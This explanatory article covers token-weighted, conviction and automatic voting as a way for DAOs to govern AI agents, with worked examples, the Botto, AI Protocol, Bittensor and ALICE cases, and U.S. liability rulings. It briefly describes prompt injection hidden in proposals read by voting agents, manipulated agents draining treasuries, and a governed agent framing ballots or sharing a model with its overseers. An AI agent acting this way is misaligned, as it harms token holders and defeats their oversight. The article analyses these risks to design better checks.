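# Token-weighted and automatic voting as a way to govern the decisions of AI agents

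## Tokens, proposals and the two roles of software

In token-weighted voting, each holder's vote counts in proportion to the digital tokens they own or that others have assigned to them. The method comes from organisations that keep their money and rules on a blockchain, some of which now use it to decide what an AI agent may do. An AI agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that works on a task over many steps and can act on its own, for instance by making payments. Holders vote within a fixed time on the agent's budget, its settings or a particular action. Because few holders vote, some organisations also let software vote on their behalf, and that software may itself be an AI.

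### Tokens, smart contracts and DAOs

A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers. Each computer checks every addition against the same rules, so no single operator can rewrite the record. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also store and run programs. A smart contract is a program that holds digital assets on a blockchain and moves them automatically according to the rules in its code. Vitalik Buterin (2014), Ethereum's co-founder, gives a simple example in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*. A client locks $500 into a contract to pay for a website. If the client agrees that the site is finished, the contract releases the money to the builder. If the client disagrees, a judge decides after seven days. The contract needs a judge because it can't inspect the website and can only act on what someone reports to it. A smart contract that supervises an AI agent has the same limit.

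A governance token is a transferable digital unit that gives its holder votes in an organisation. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, records how many tokens each holder owns. Holders can sell their tokens on an exchange, so the right to vote has a market price and can change hands in minutes. The organisation is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which keeps its rules and treasury in smart contracts and changes them by a vote of its members. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, compares most DAOs to public companies, with token holders in the place of shareholders and a blockchain counting the votes instead of one trusted party.

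The usual rule is one token, one vote. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this the main mechanism of DAOs and says it appeals because it gives people with a larger stake in the system more say over it. The survey adds that the rule is inherently plutocratic, since people can gain power by accumulating wealth. Holders can also assign their votes to a delegate, a person or program that casts those votes while the holders keep their tokens.

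### The path of a proposal

OpenZeppelin, whose ready-made smart contracts many DAOs build on, explains in *How to set up on-chain governance* that a proposal consists of a description in ordinary language and a list of actions in code. Each action names a contract to call, the instruction to give it and any sum to send. In the guide's example, the description reads "Give grant to team", and the single action tells a token contract to transfer a stated amount from the treasury to the team's address. Only the actions have any effect, so a voter who reads only the description is trusting someone else to have checked that the code matches it.

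Once someone submits the proposal, a waiting period begins, which lasts one day in the guide. When it ends, the voting contract fixes each account's voting power based on token balances at that moment. Tokens bought afterwards therefore carry no vote on this proposal, and nobody can vote again by moving their tokens to a second account. Voting then stays open for a week. Only delegates can vote, so a holder who wants to vote directly must first name their own account as delegate. Tokens whose owners have never named a delegate are not counted.

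When the week is over, the contract checks that the votes in favour outnumber those against and that the votes cast reach the quorum, the minimum number needed for the result to count. Most organisations using this software set the quorum at 4 per cent of all tokens. A proposal that passes both tests enters a timelock, a compulsory delay before execution, during which members who dislike the decision can take their money out. The contract then carries out the actions exactly as the proposer wrote them.

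Many organisations follow this path only in part. Voting on a blockchain costs a fee each time, so many votes are held on Snapshot, a website where holders can vote for free. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) point out in *Slaying the Dragon* that the organisation may not honour the result of a Snapshot vote. How binding a token vote is depends on who can move the money without it. As Allen and colleagues observe, a small group of trusted signers often controls the treasury, and many DAOs also have a security council that can overturn a vote it suspects of fraud.

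### From The DAO to AI agents

Buterin's 2014 essay summed up a DAO as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". The program would make the decisions and hire people for the jobs it could not do. He called an organisation in which humans made the decisions by voting a decentralised organisation. To tell the two apart, he asked whether a majority of members combining to steer the organisation was a fault, as in a DAO, or the whole point, as in a decentralised organisation. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) records that the term now refers to organisations that people set up as smart contracts on an existing blockchain, and most of these decide by member vote. By Buterin's test, those are not DAOs. His distinction still helps explain why capture, meaning control of a collective decision by a party that uses it against the interest of the other members,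 is hard to identify under token voting. A majority that combines to win a vote has broken no rule, so whether it has captured the decision depends on how it uses the result.

The first DAO to attract wide attention was an investment fund called The DAO. It opened on 30 April 2016 with a 28-day sale of tokens. By 21 May it held more than $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, from over 11,000 investors. Contractors were to submit proposals, volunteer curators would check who the contractors were and whether their projects were legal, and token holders would vote on which to fund. The fund had no directors. Its largest investor held less than 4 per cent of the tokens, though the top hundred held about 46 per cent.

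The fund never made an investment. Outside programmers had found that its code allowed "recursive calls", in which a program withdrawing money could ask for the same money again before the contract had recorded the first payment. By 14 June developers had proposed repairs, but these had to wait for the members' approval. On 17 June an attacker used the flaw to move 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund and worth some $50 million, into a separate account. The fund's rules froze that account for 28 days, which gave the wider Ethereum community time to argue and then, on 20 July, to alter the blockchain itself so that investors could recover their ether. Some users rejected the change and kept using the unaltered blockchain, which survives as Ethereum Classic. People also disagreed about whether this was theft, since the attacker had done only what the code permitted.

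Both the loss and the rescue are relevant to governing AI agents. The vote was too slow to prevent the loss, but a fixed delay made the rescue possible. However, the rescue came from outside the organisation, and its members could not have ordered it by voting.

In the summer of 2020, lending and exchange services such as Compound and Uniswap adopted token voting, issuing governance tokens and passing control from their founding teams to token holders. AI projects followed later. Weiss describes Botto, a DAO that manages an "autonomous AI artist" whose works have sold for millions of dollars. According to Allen and colleagues, Bittensor, a network that trains AI across many separately owned machines, uses token-weighted votes to govern its sub-networks and distribute rewards. They also name two companies, Modulus Labs and Giza, that are exploring DAOs for networks that run AI models, where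 token holders vote on the network's technical settings but not on the models themselves.

### The governed agent and the voting agent

Software can have two roles in such an organisation. The governed agent is the AI agent whose actions, budget or settings are subject to the vote. A voting agent is software that casts votes on a token holder's behalf. It may be a few lines of code that approve any payment under a certain size, or a language model that reads each proposal and decides how to vote.

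The difficulty in governing an agent by vote is ensuring that the agent follows the result. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, stresses that nobody can undo a completed blockchain transaction, and that a manipulated agent with access to funds could empty an account before a human intervened. A smart contract can guard against this by blocking any payment that token holders have not approved. It has much less control over the agent's reasoning, because language models run on ordinary computers away from the blockchain. For such models, Allen and colleagues write, the link between a vote and its enforcement is broken. If holders vote to change the agent's instructions, someone with access to the machine has to make the change, and the voting contract cannot check that it happened.

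The worry with a voting agent is that its votes bind the organisation but may not be the ones its owner would have cast. Balietti and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The agent has little information from outside the DAO, so it can miss a change in circumstances. The owner can come to trust the agent, stop paying attention, and never tell it about a change of mind. Even an agent that follows its owner's wishes exactly can fall to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads. Prompt injection seems especially serious here because the agent reads the proposal, which is written by the person who wants it passed.

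*Slaying the Dragon* also mentions Ailve DAO, a project where one AI analyses the proposals, votes on them and pays out the money. Because the same AI fills both roles, voting no longer provides the check it was supposed to. The same problem could be harder to see if a hundred token holders used agents that all ran on the same model as the agent they were supervising. A voting contract records accounts and token balances, so it would accept those votes without showing that the agents shared a model.

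### An example organisation

All the numerical examples of how these rules work use the same imaginary organisation. It has issued 1,000,000 governance tokens, priced at $10 each, to 6,110 holders.

| Holders | Tokens each | Value each | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | $1,200,000 | 12% |
| 9 | 30,000 | $300,000 | 27% |
| 6,100 | 100 | $1,000 | 61% |

An AI agent manages the organisation's treasury of $2 million. A proposal needs a quorum of 150,000 votes, or 15 per cent of the tokens, which is stricter than the customary 4 per cent. If the quorum is met, it passes if a simple majority of the votes cast support it.

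### Why holders let software vote

Suppose the agent makes 30 payments a day, of $100 each, for data and computing time, and every payment needs a vote. If each vote stays open for a week, 210 proposals would be open at any time. A holder who spent five minutes on each new proposal would spend two and a half hours a day reading. If losses fall on holders in proportion to their tokens, someone with 100 tokens has one cent at stake in each payment, or 30 cents a day, so it makes sense for them not to read the proposals. The largest holder has $360 a day at stake and might find it worth hiring someone to read them.

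Members of human-run DAOs already have many proposals to vote on. *DAO-AI* (2025), which presents a language-model system for making such decisions, tested it on 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs, an average of more than 400 each. Turnout is low even without AI agents adding more proposals, at around 6 per cent by one estimate that Balietti and colleagues cite. In January 2026, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, Buterin called the prevailing model of a treasury controlled by token holders inefficient, named decision fatigue as one of the problems new designs should address, and suggested AI as part of the answer.

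An organisation could also ask its holders for fewer decisions. They might approve a monthly budget of $90,000 and let the agent make its 900 payments unsupervised. This takes little of the holders' time and is probably right for much routine spending, but they no longer review individual payments, which a manipulated agent would use to do its damage. Automatic voting is meant to keep that review without requiring holders to read every proposal. A holder can set standing rules, which are conditions fixed in advance under which software casts the vote without asking again, or appoint a language model as delegate to judge each case.

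Balietti and colleagues suggest that agents voting to their owners' specifications would eliminate low participation, even on a Sunday night or during the summer holidays. That is plausible if participation means only that votes are cast. If 1,500 of the small holders in the example switched on such software, it would cast 150,000 votes on every proposal and meet the quorum each time, whether or not anyone had read what the agent proposed to do.

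## How a token-weighted vote is counted

The count starts before anyone votes, when the voting system records how many tokens each account holds. Snapshot does this when someone creates the proposal, which *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) describes as the usual practice. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, confirms that for votes on a blockchain, the system generally records balances after a waiting period. OpenZeppelin points out that a long wait gives holders who have deposited their tokens elsewhere time to retrieve them. It also gives anyone who wants more votes time to buy tokens.

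A fixed record offers some defence against borrowed votes as well as double voting, but it also lets a holder sell every token on the first day of a week-long vote and still vote on the last day, with no money left at stake. MakerDAO, a lending service, used a continuous count instead. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) explains that a holder who withdrew tokens from MakerDAO's voting contract also withdrew the votes they had cast with them.

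### The formula

Each account's recorded tokens, including any that other holders have delegated to it, then become votes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts this in general form with a weight function *f*: an account with *t* tokens casts *f(t)* votes. Under one token, one vote, *f(t)* = *t*. Other systems use a different function, such as the square root, which gives an account with 100 tokens ten votes. The count then adds up the weights on each side:

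- *F* = the sum of *f(t)* over all accounts voting for
- *A* = the sum of *f(t)* over all accounts voting against
- *B* = the sum of *f(t)* over all accounts abstaining

A proposal passes if it meets two conditions:

- Quorum: *F* + *A* + *B* ≥ *Q*
- Threshold: *F* ≥ *A* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

*Q* is the quorum, and *q* is the share of for-and-against votes that must be in favour. If the organisation requires two-thirds, *q* / (1 − *q*) equals 2, so votes in favour must be at least double the votes against. For a simple majority, this ratio equals 1. An organisation that wants a tie to fail, as the example organisation does, replaces "at least" with "more than".

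Organisations differ over which votes count towards the quorum, and this can change the result. Suppose holders of 140,000 tokens support a proposal in the example organisation, where the quorum is 150,000, and the only opponent holds 30,000. If every vote counts, the opponent's vote against brings the total to 170,000 and the proposal passes. It would have failed if the opponent had not voted. OpenZeppelin's standard counting module avoids this by counting only votes for and abstentions towards the quorum. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* describes a stricter system, which requires at least 400,000 votes in favour as well as a majority of the votes cast.

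The size of the quorum varies too. According to Han and colleagues, the trading service Bancor required 20 per cent for votes on fees and 35 per cent for changes to its governance, while MakerDAO had no quorum. When turnout is low, a high quorum blocks most proposals and a low one lets a handful of accounts pass them.

Some ballots offer more than yes and no. Han and colleagues describe a vote at Aave, another lending service, on how much risk to allow in its loans. Holders could choose "Aggressive", "Moderate", "Conservative" or "Abstain". On such a ballot the option with the most votes normally wins, even if it has less than half of them.

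### Five holders out of 6,110

Suppose all ten large holders in the example organisation vote, along with 5 per cent of the small ones. The large holders cast 390,000 votes and 305 small holders cast 30,500, for a total of 420,500, which is well above the quorum. If nobody abstains, a proposal needs more than 210,250 votes to pass.

| In favour (everyone else votes against) | For | Against | Result |
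|---|---|---|---|
| Largest holder and three of the nine | 210,000 | 210,500 | Fails |
| Largest holder and four of the nine | 240,000 | 180,500 | Passes |
| Seven of the nine, without the largest | 210,000 | 210,500 | Fails |
| Eight of the nine, without the largest | 240,000 | 180,500 | Passes |

Five holders with 24 per cent of the tokens can therefore outvote the other 310 people who took part. The small holders matter only when the large ones are almost evenly split. In the first row, the proposal would pass if three small holders changed sides. If the other five large holders also opposed the five, it would take 900 small holders voting against the proposal to defeat it, about 15 per cent of them instead of 5. The vote would then be tied, and a proposal fails if the vote is tied.

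A two-thirds threshold would raise the number of holders needed from five to seven. The quorum would not stop the five, since their own votes exceed it. The largest holder and one of the nine together have exactly 150,000 votes, so they could pass a proposal if nobody else voted.

### Carrying out the result

When holders vote on the blockchain, the contract carries out a successful proposal without any official's approval. OpenZeppelin's software lets an organisation allow any account to trigger this step, so nobody can block a decision by failing to trigger it.

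On Snapshot, a holder votes by signing a message with the key that controls their tokens. The website then looks up the recorded balance and adds the votes to the tally. Someone then has to carry out the decision. Han and colleagues write that the organisation's core team usually does this for minor matters. For more important ones, it is often done by a group of signers who share control of an account that releases money only when several of them approve. The signers can refuse, so they can block a malicious proposal but also ignore a legitimate one.

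Organisations accept this mainly because of cost. Han and colleagues cite an average fee of about $10 for an Ethereum transaction in 2021, with votes sometimes costing as much as $170. The average fee would be a thousand times the one cent that a small holder in the example has at stake in each of the agent's payments. The review also cites a study by Laturnus in which 24 per cent of holders took part in a typical Snapshot vote and about 11 per cent in votes on a blockchain. Fees have since fallen sharply on newer networks that run on top of Ethereum. Some organisations now combine the two methods. Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain accounts readable names, holds a Snapshot vote first and then a binding vote on the blockchain for changes to its contracts.

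The choice depends on how often the governed agent needs a decision. A few signers can reasonably carry out the result of a monthly vote on its budget. If they had to approve 30 payments a day, they would be reviewing the payments themselves, and the token vote would add little.

### Should votes follow tokens?

The main argument for weighting votes by tokens is that the people with the most at stake should decide. If the agent wastes $100,000 of the treasury, the largest holder bears about $12,000 of the loss and a small holder $10. Han and colleagues connect this to an argument from research on company shares, that tying votes to ownership can make a firm more valuable by aligning investors' interests with the firm's.

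Token weighting also works without anyone knowing who the voters are. A holder who spreads 30,000 tokens over 300 accounts still has 30,000 votes, so the organisation doesn't have to check that each account belongs to a different person. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026), which compares voting rules for a new DAO, calls the method simple and quick but warns that it can lead to vote buying and rule by the wealthy.

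The argument from stakes holds only if a decision affects voters solely through their tokens. Suppose the five deciding holders also own a company that sells data to the agent, and they vote to have the agent overpay the company by $100,000. They lose $24,000 as token holders but gain $100,000 as owners of the company. The other 6,105 holders lose $76,000. The vote count would be the same if the five believed the data was worth the price.

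In an earlier study of 179 major DAOs, Han, Lee and Li found evidence that concentrated ownership held back the growth of the services these organisations ran. They attribute this to large holders, who can use their votes at the expense of the service's users, some of whom then leave.

Token weighting may also discourage honest voting. Han and colleagues report a theoretical result by Tsoukalas and Falk about holders who vote strategically to raise the value of their tokens. Because a vote matters only if it changes the outcome, a strategic holder considers what the others must know for the result to be close enough for one vote to decide it. The holder may then vote on that guess instead of their own information.

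People who own no tokens cannot vote, even on decisions that affect them. An agent that answers customers, publishes articles or buys personal data can harm people outside the organisation. Weighting votes by tokens is therefore easier to defend for payments from the treasury, where token holders bear nearly all of any loss, than for an agent that deals with the public.

### Conviction voting

Some organisations use conviction voting, which counts how long holders support a proposal as well as how many tokens they place behind it. Holders can add their tokens at any time, and their support, or conviction, grows the longer they leave them there. A proposal passes as soon as its conviction crosses a threshold, which is higher for proposals that request a larger share of the treasury. *Conviction Voting*, a guide from Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source projects, traces the method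 to the researcher Michael Zargham and says that the online community 1Hive was the first to use it for real spending.

At each step, the system keeps a fixed fraction α of the conviction a proposal already has and adds the tokens now supporting it:

new conviction = α × old conviction + supporting tokens

If support stays constant, conviction rises quickly at first and then levels off. *The Trigger Function*, a technical note on 1Hive's design, derives the threshold. As a share of the most conviction that all tokens together could ever produce, it is

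ρ / (β − *r*/*R*)²

where *r* is the sum requested, *R* is the treasury, β is an upper limit on the share that one proposal can take, and ρ sets how demanding the rule is overall. The note uses β = 0.2, ρ = 0.0025 and α = 0.794, which means that old conviction halves every three steps.

With those settings, a $100 payment from the example organisation's $2 million treasury needs conviction equal to the lasting support of 6.3 per cent of all tokens. A $100,000 payment needs 11.1 per cent, and a $300,000 payment needs every token. If the system updates once a day, the largest holder, with 12 per cent, could pass the $100 payment alone on the fourth day and the $100,000 payment on the twelfth. In the ordinary vote above, the same holder needed four allies. Opponents cannot vote against a proposal in this basic version, although Gitcoin describes one community that lets members challenge proposals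 for breaking its agreed rules.

Stricter settings would stop a single holder from doing this, but Gitcoin warns that poor settings can stall funding or make it trivial to obtain. Conviction voting is good at preventing sudden swings, because someone who arrives with a large block of tokens has to wait before it carries its full weight, but it still favours large holders. *Hybrid-DAOs* (2024) adds that people may stick with a proposal they no longer prefer, since their support for a new one has to build up from nothing. The method could set an agent's budget, but it is too slow for routine payments because it would delay each one for days.

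Bittensor, the network for training AI, uses a related rule to decide who owns its sub-networks. Holders lock a sub-network's tokens in support of an account, and that account's conviction gradually rises towards the amount locked. Bittensor's official guide, *Conviction locks*, says that once a sub-network is a year old, ownership passes automatically to the leading account if its conviction exceeds 18 per cent of the eligible tokens. In the guide's example, one participant has locked 1.2 million of the 6 million eligible tokens. At the rate the guide gives, that participant's conviction would cross the threshold of 1.08 million after about 100 days. A fifth of the eligible tokens would then be enough to take over the sub-network without a majority voting for it. When conviction launched in May 2026, TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here's how to track which subnets are locking up* reported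 that the takeover mechanism was not yet switched on.

### The author's advantage

Whoever writes a proposal chooses the options, their wording and their order. Political scientists and economists call this agenda power. In companies, management holds this power. Its proposals rarely fail, and it wins close votes more often than chance would predict. A DAO has no management in this sense, but its votes are just as one-sided. For example, an earlier study of the lending service Compound found that, on average, 88.6 per cent of the votes on a proposal were in favour.

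To find out why, Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes cast on Snapshot between October 2020 and November 2023. They measured how each option's share of the voting power on a ballot varied with three features: whether the proposal's author had voted for the option, whether it expressed approval, and whether it came first in the list. These features often occur together, because authors tend to put "Yes" first and then vote for it. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate each feature's association with the share while holding the other two constant and allowing for lasting differences between organisations.

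| Feature of the option | Estimated advantage in share of voting power |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It expresses approval | 27.1 percentage points |
| It is listed first, not second | 7.7 percentage points |

Part of the author's advantage comes from the author's own votes. Balietti and colleagues measured this on proposals where both the author and at least one other person with voting power had voted. The advantage there was 45.6 points, and it fell to 29.7 when they removed the author's votes, so about a third came from the author's own tokens and the rest from other voters. The headline figure of 58.8 points also includes proposals with only one vote, where the author's option automatically gets 100 per cent if that vote is the author's. Excluding proposals with fewer than two votes lowers the estimate to 39.7 points.

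The advantage is almost the same, at 57.6 points, when every voter counts equally, so large holders do not explain the rest of it. Proposal authors also usually vote early, so they do not seem to be merely joining the winning side. Among 24,191 proposals with at least ten voters, the author voted first in 54.2 per cent and before half of the other voters in 83.5 per cent. Snapshot normally shows the author's identity, each vote and the running total while voting is open, so later voters can see the author's choice and follow it.

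The order of the options matters most in combination with the choice of the proposal's author. Excluding the author's own votes, the author's option had an advantage of 42.4 points when it was listed first and 17.6 points when it was not. The preference for approval shrank from 27.1 to 7.7 points in proposals where the author had voted, which suggests that much of it was support for whatever the author wanted.

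The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that authors persuade anyone. The options that authors choose may do well because they are good. Many organisations also discuss proposals in a forum and drop the unpopular ones before a formal vote, so the data contain mainly proposals that people already expected to pass. Authors may also have agreed on the outcome with other voters in advance. Still, the author's advantage was smaller, at 27 to 33 points, in the largest financial protocols, where more money is at stake and more people vote. This would fit with some voters following the author because checking the proposal isn't worth their time, although the estimates for this smaller group of protocols are much less precise.

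Balietti and colleagues suggest three easy changes: showing how much of the total comes from the author's own votes, listing options in random order, and hiding the running total until voting closes.

### When the governed agent writes the proposals

Applying these findings to AI agents is an inference, because the study identified proposal authors only by their blockchain accounts and did not examine AI agents separately. In the example organisation, the governed agent would write all 30 payment proposals a day. If it owned no tokens, it would lack the part of the advantage that comes from the author's own votes, and later voters would have no early vote from it to follow. The rest of the advantage might well remain, because the agent would know more about its work than almost any holder, and holders with one cent at stake would have little reason to check its proposals. But they might trust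 an AI agent less than a founder they know.

The agent could still influence the vote by choosing the options, even if holders distrusted it. Suppose it asks them to renew its monthly budget of $90,000 and would get nothing if they voted no. Most holders might prefer $45,000, but if they would rather pay $90,000 than stop the work, the proposal passes. The agent could get this result just by asking for the sum that best suited its task, without deceiving anyone or intending to manipulate the vote.

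Random ordering and hidden totals would not help with this, because the option that most holders want is missing from the ballot. The organisation could have someone other than the agent draft budget proposals, or require every budget ballot to include a lower figure. It could also decide in advance that if holders reject a budget, the agent receives a smaller sum that covers essential work, so that they could refuse a request without shutting the agent down.

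## AI systems governed by token votes, and who is legally responsible

According to Allen and colleagues, the mainstream AI community has yet to meaningfully adopt decentralised governance, so the working examples come from blockchain projects. Most of these let token holders decide narrower questions than what an agent may do, such as which of an AI's pictures to sell or how much money it gets to trade with.

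### Botto

Botto, an AI artist, makes 350 new images a week, and its community decides which one to sell. According to Botto's *Voting Points (VP)*, voters compare two images at a time and spend points on their favourites. Holders get one point a week for each token they stake (deposit in the project's contract) and lose any points they don't use. Someone with no tokens gets 100 points a week for logging in. At the end of the week, the image with the most points goes on sale, and the software removes the 349 images with the fewest points from the pool.

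The votes also train the algorithm that makes the images, so they affect later work. Voters may have mixed motives, because Botto puts 40 per cent of the auction proceeds into rewards for participants who have staked tokens. These participants gain from picking images they expect collectors to buy, whatever they think of the images as art.

The only human contribution Botto lists, apart from voting, is correcting small errors in the descriptions of works about to be sold. In the last week of each 13-week period, the AI picks a work itself, and there is no vote or auction.

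Changes to how Botto works go through a separate process. Botto's *Governance Process* sets out a week of debate followed by a 72-hour vote on Snapshot. Only staked tokens count, and Botto's *Snapshot Votes* gives a quorum of 500,000 tokens and a two-thirds threshold. According to Botto's *Governance*, these votes cover matters such as the image-making software, exhibitions and experiments with new media.

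Several of these votes have reduced the community's own role. In July 2024, *BIP-55* (verox.eth, 2024) proposed letting someone called the Guardian add new image models without a fresh vote. The models had to be open source, and the Guardian would have to drop any that held less than 5 per cent of the voting pool at the end of a period. A year later, *BIP-76* (MannyBotto, 2025) proposed that Botto choose the descriptions of its own works. Holders had voted on the descriptions because the early language models were unreliable, and MannyBotto argued that this safeguard was no longer needed.

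In May 2026, *BIP-96* (MannyBotto, 2026) proposed the most ambitious change, a 13-week trial in which Botto would pick its own favourite each week from the 20 leading images and publish its reasons. The voters' choice would still be the one sold, and the arrangement could become permanent only after another vote. On the same day, *BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026) proposed a limit of 100,000 points per account on any single image, to stop large holders from deciding the weekly sale alone.

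| Date | Proposal | Tokens for | Tokens against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Guardian may add image models | 790,000 | 0 | Passed |
| May 2025 | Botto chooses its own descriptions | 1,230,000 | 0 | Passed |
| May 2026 | Trial of Botto choosing its weekly work | 3,250,000 | 0 | Passed |
| May 2026 | Limit on one account's points per image | 1,290,000 | 2,120,000 | Failed |

Even under the proposed limit, one account could still have counted for as much as 1,000 people voting with their free points. The vote on the limit was weighted by tokens, so the holders it would have restricted could help defeat it. The vote totals alone do not show whether they did.

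Without the DAO's approval, the project also issued passes carrying voting points, which changed who could vote. MannyBotto (2026) acknowledged this in *BIP-103* and asked holders to approve the passes afterward.

Voters turn down almost everything Botto makes, but in an ordinary week this did not overrule Botto, because it had no favourite of its own. The 2026 trial gave it one, so each week in which voters preferred another image would be a small case of holders overruling an AI. If holders then made the arrangement permanent, they would give up the power to overrule Botto and keep only the choice of the 20 finalists.

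### The AI Protocol

The AI Protocol is a set of smart contracts for creating and trading AI characters. Anyone who holds its token, ALI, counts as a member. In December 2022 members voted on a constitution that forbids content that sexually exploits children, among other things. Violators can be suspended or permanently banned. The vote was open for a week, and 17 accounts with a combined 4.1 million tokens took part.

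Software does most of the daily enforcement. Alethea's *Protocol Governance*, a guide from the company behind the project, describes filters that block the creation of a character or reply when they detect a forbidden keyword. Doubtful cases may go to a token vote. The weakness is that the process relies on the filter to identify doubtful cases. A harmful character whose creator avoided the listed words would pass, and nobody would vote on it until somebody noticed.

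Token holders have voted on specific characters at least twice. AI Protocol's *Phase 3 of Progressive Decentralization* lists two early votes on removing characters that broke the constitution, and presents them as enforcement of its rules. Among the projects here, these votes come closest to holders shutting down an AI. But the holders were judging characters that users had already made, and they could not have started the process themselves, because until 2026 only proposals from the project's developers went to a vote.

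That changed after a one-day vote in January 2026, which passed with 14.29 million tokens in favour and none against. Anyone with at least 10 million tokens can now submit a proposal, and the project says the results will be binding. The threshold is more than twice the number of tokens cast on the whole constitution. A holder with exactly 10 million would have controlled 70 per cent of the January vote, so at that turnout anyone able to make a proposal could also pass it alone.

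### Bittensor and ALICE

Bittensor uses tokens to decide which AI systems get paid. In each of its sub-networks, miners run AI models and validators score their work. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains how software turns those scores into payments, weighting each validator's scores by its stake. To stop a minority from overpaying miners it favors, the software finds the highest score for each miner that a set majority of the stake supports, and lowers any higher score to that level.

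Suppose three validators with 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the threshold for a majority is half the stake. Validators with 60 per cent of the stake gave at least 0.3, but validators with only 25 per cent gave more, so the software cuts the 0.9 to 0.3. This works only while honest validators hold most of the stake, as Bittensor acknowledges, because a dishonest majority could set the scores itself.

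According to Value The Markets' *Understanding Bittensor's Taoflow Upgrade and Its Impact on Emission Distribution*, each sub-network's share of rewards depends on how much money holders move into or out of it, not on a vote, and a sub-network with sustained outflows gets nothing. Neither method lets holders decide what a model may do. A miner with poor scores earns little, but the scoring does not stop it from running its model.

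Control of the network is more centralised than this suggests. Bittensor stated in mid-2026 that there was no voting on the blockchain, because developers had removed an older "senate" of large validators. Three people, known as the Triumvirate, could change the network's software. Under a planned replacement, two of the three would have to approve a change before two reviewing bodies of 16 members each considered it. Bittensor's documentation is inconsistent about whether the replacement has launched. *Governance* gives its launch date as 24 June 2026, but another guide describes it as unreleased that month and warns that the review would add no check until the two bodies had members.

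ALICE, a trading agent on the Internet Computer blockchain, comes closer to the arrangement in the example organisation. Its token holders vote on transfers from the treasury, and one proposal passed by 77.2 per cent to 0.4. In the forum thread *Alice sns dao manifesto*, a representative of CodeGov, a group with a large influence over the vote, pointed out that the DAO did not control the programs that ran the agent. Whoever did might be able to take the money. CodeGov had voted for the latest proposal, but the representative wrote that it could not keep doing so on those terms.

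The other holders seemed unconcerned, and the thread shows no sign of theft. But the objection applies to any agent that receives its budget by vote, because holders can approve every transfer and still have no say over what happens to the money afterward.

### Virtuals and announced features

Virtuals is a platform where people launch AI agents that each have their own tradable token. Owning an agent's token does not necessarily give the owner any control over the agent, so Virtuals is not as clear an example of governing an AI by vote as it appears. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, describe Virtuals as using community feedback to develop adaptive governance, in which AI agents study past participation and recommend changes to the voting rules or rewards. They found this idea in the promotional material of several projects, but found no deployment they could verify.

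The survey, since revised with data up to September 2026, also gives a rough idea of how rare votes over agents are. Of the 855 projects classified, 750 had a usable description, and only 44 of those descriptions mentioned governance and an agent in the same sentence. In 23 of the 44, the token gave its holders votes, but the agent was only the product for sale. Another 11 described rules for what agents may do, and 10 described agents that take part in governance themselves.

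These figures come from the projects' own descriptions, so they would omit a project that governs its agents without mentioning it and include one that only plans to do so. Shen and colleagues also looked for agents that check whether an organisation has carried out a vote correctly. They found no project reporting one in production, so the problem at ALICE has no automatic remedy for now.

### When token holders can be sued

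An AI agent cannot be sued in its own name under current law, so anyone it harms has to seek compensation from a person or organisation behind it. The builder or operator may be liable under ordinary negligence law. Token holders may also be liable, depending largely on the kind of organisation they belong to. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger et al., 2026) proposes DAOs that would run robots and energy systems, where failures could injure people. The paper notes that a DAO could operate without a "legal wrapper", meaning a registered company or similar body, and lists legal exposure among the risks.

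In the United States, people who run a business together for profit without registering it can form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner can then be personally liable for the partnership's debts. Three cases have tested how this applies to DAOs, though none involved an AI agent.

The first came from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. In September 2022 it sued Ooki DAO, which ran a trading service, for offering products that only registered firms could sell. The founders had transferred control from their company to the DAO, partly because they believed this would put the service beyond the reach of regulators. The CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association made up of the token holders who had voted. It delivered the lawsuit through the website's help chat and a post on the DAO's forum, and a federal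 judge in California accepted this as valid delivery. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* establishes that a court can hold a DAO responsible, but it is weaker evidence on whether its members are personally liable, because the judgment was against the organisation and no one contested the case on its merits. In a separate settlement, the CFTC held the two founders personally liable, partly because they had voted as token holders. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented. She objected to making people liable because they had voted, and warned that this would discourage good governance.

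A private lawsuit against the same organisation, under its earlier name, bZx DAO, involved harm closer to what an AI agent might do. A hacker tricked one of the developers and stole about $55 million, and users who lost money sued for negligence. In March 2023, the federal court in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its governance tokens were partners. The users could therefore pursue their claim against people who had not caused the theft.

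Lido pools its customers' ether and earns rewards for helping to run Ethereum. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens argued that they were unregistered securities. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the investor had adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership, with the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly among its partners. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not describe enough involvement by that firm.

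The rulings in *Sarcuni* and *Samuels* allowed the claims to proceed but did not find that any holder owed money. *Samuels* suggests that owning tokens may not be enough to make a holder liable, and that courts will look at how far the holder took part in running the organisation.

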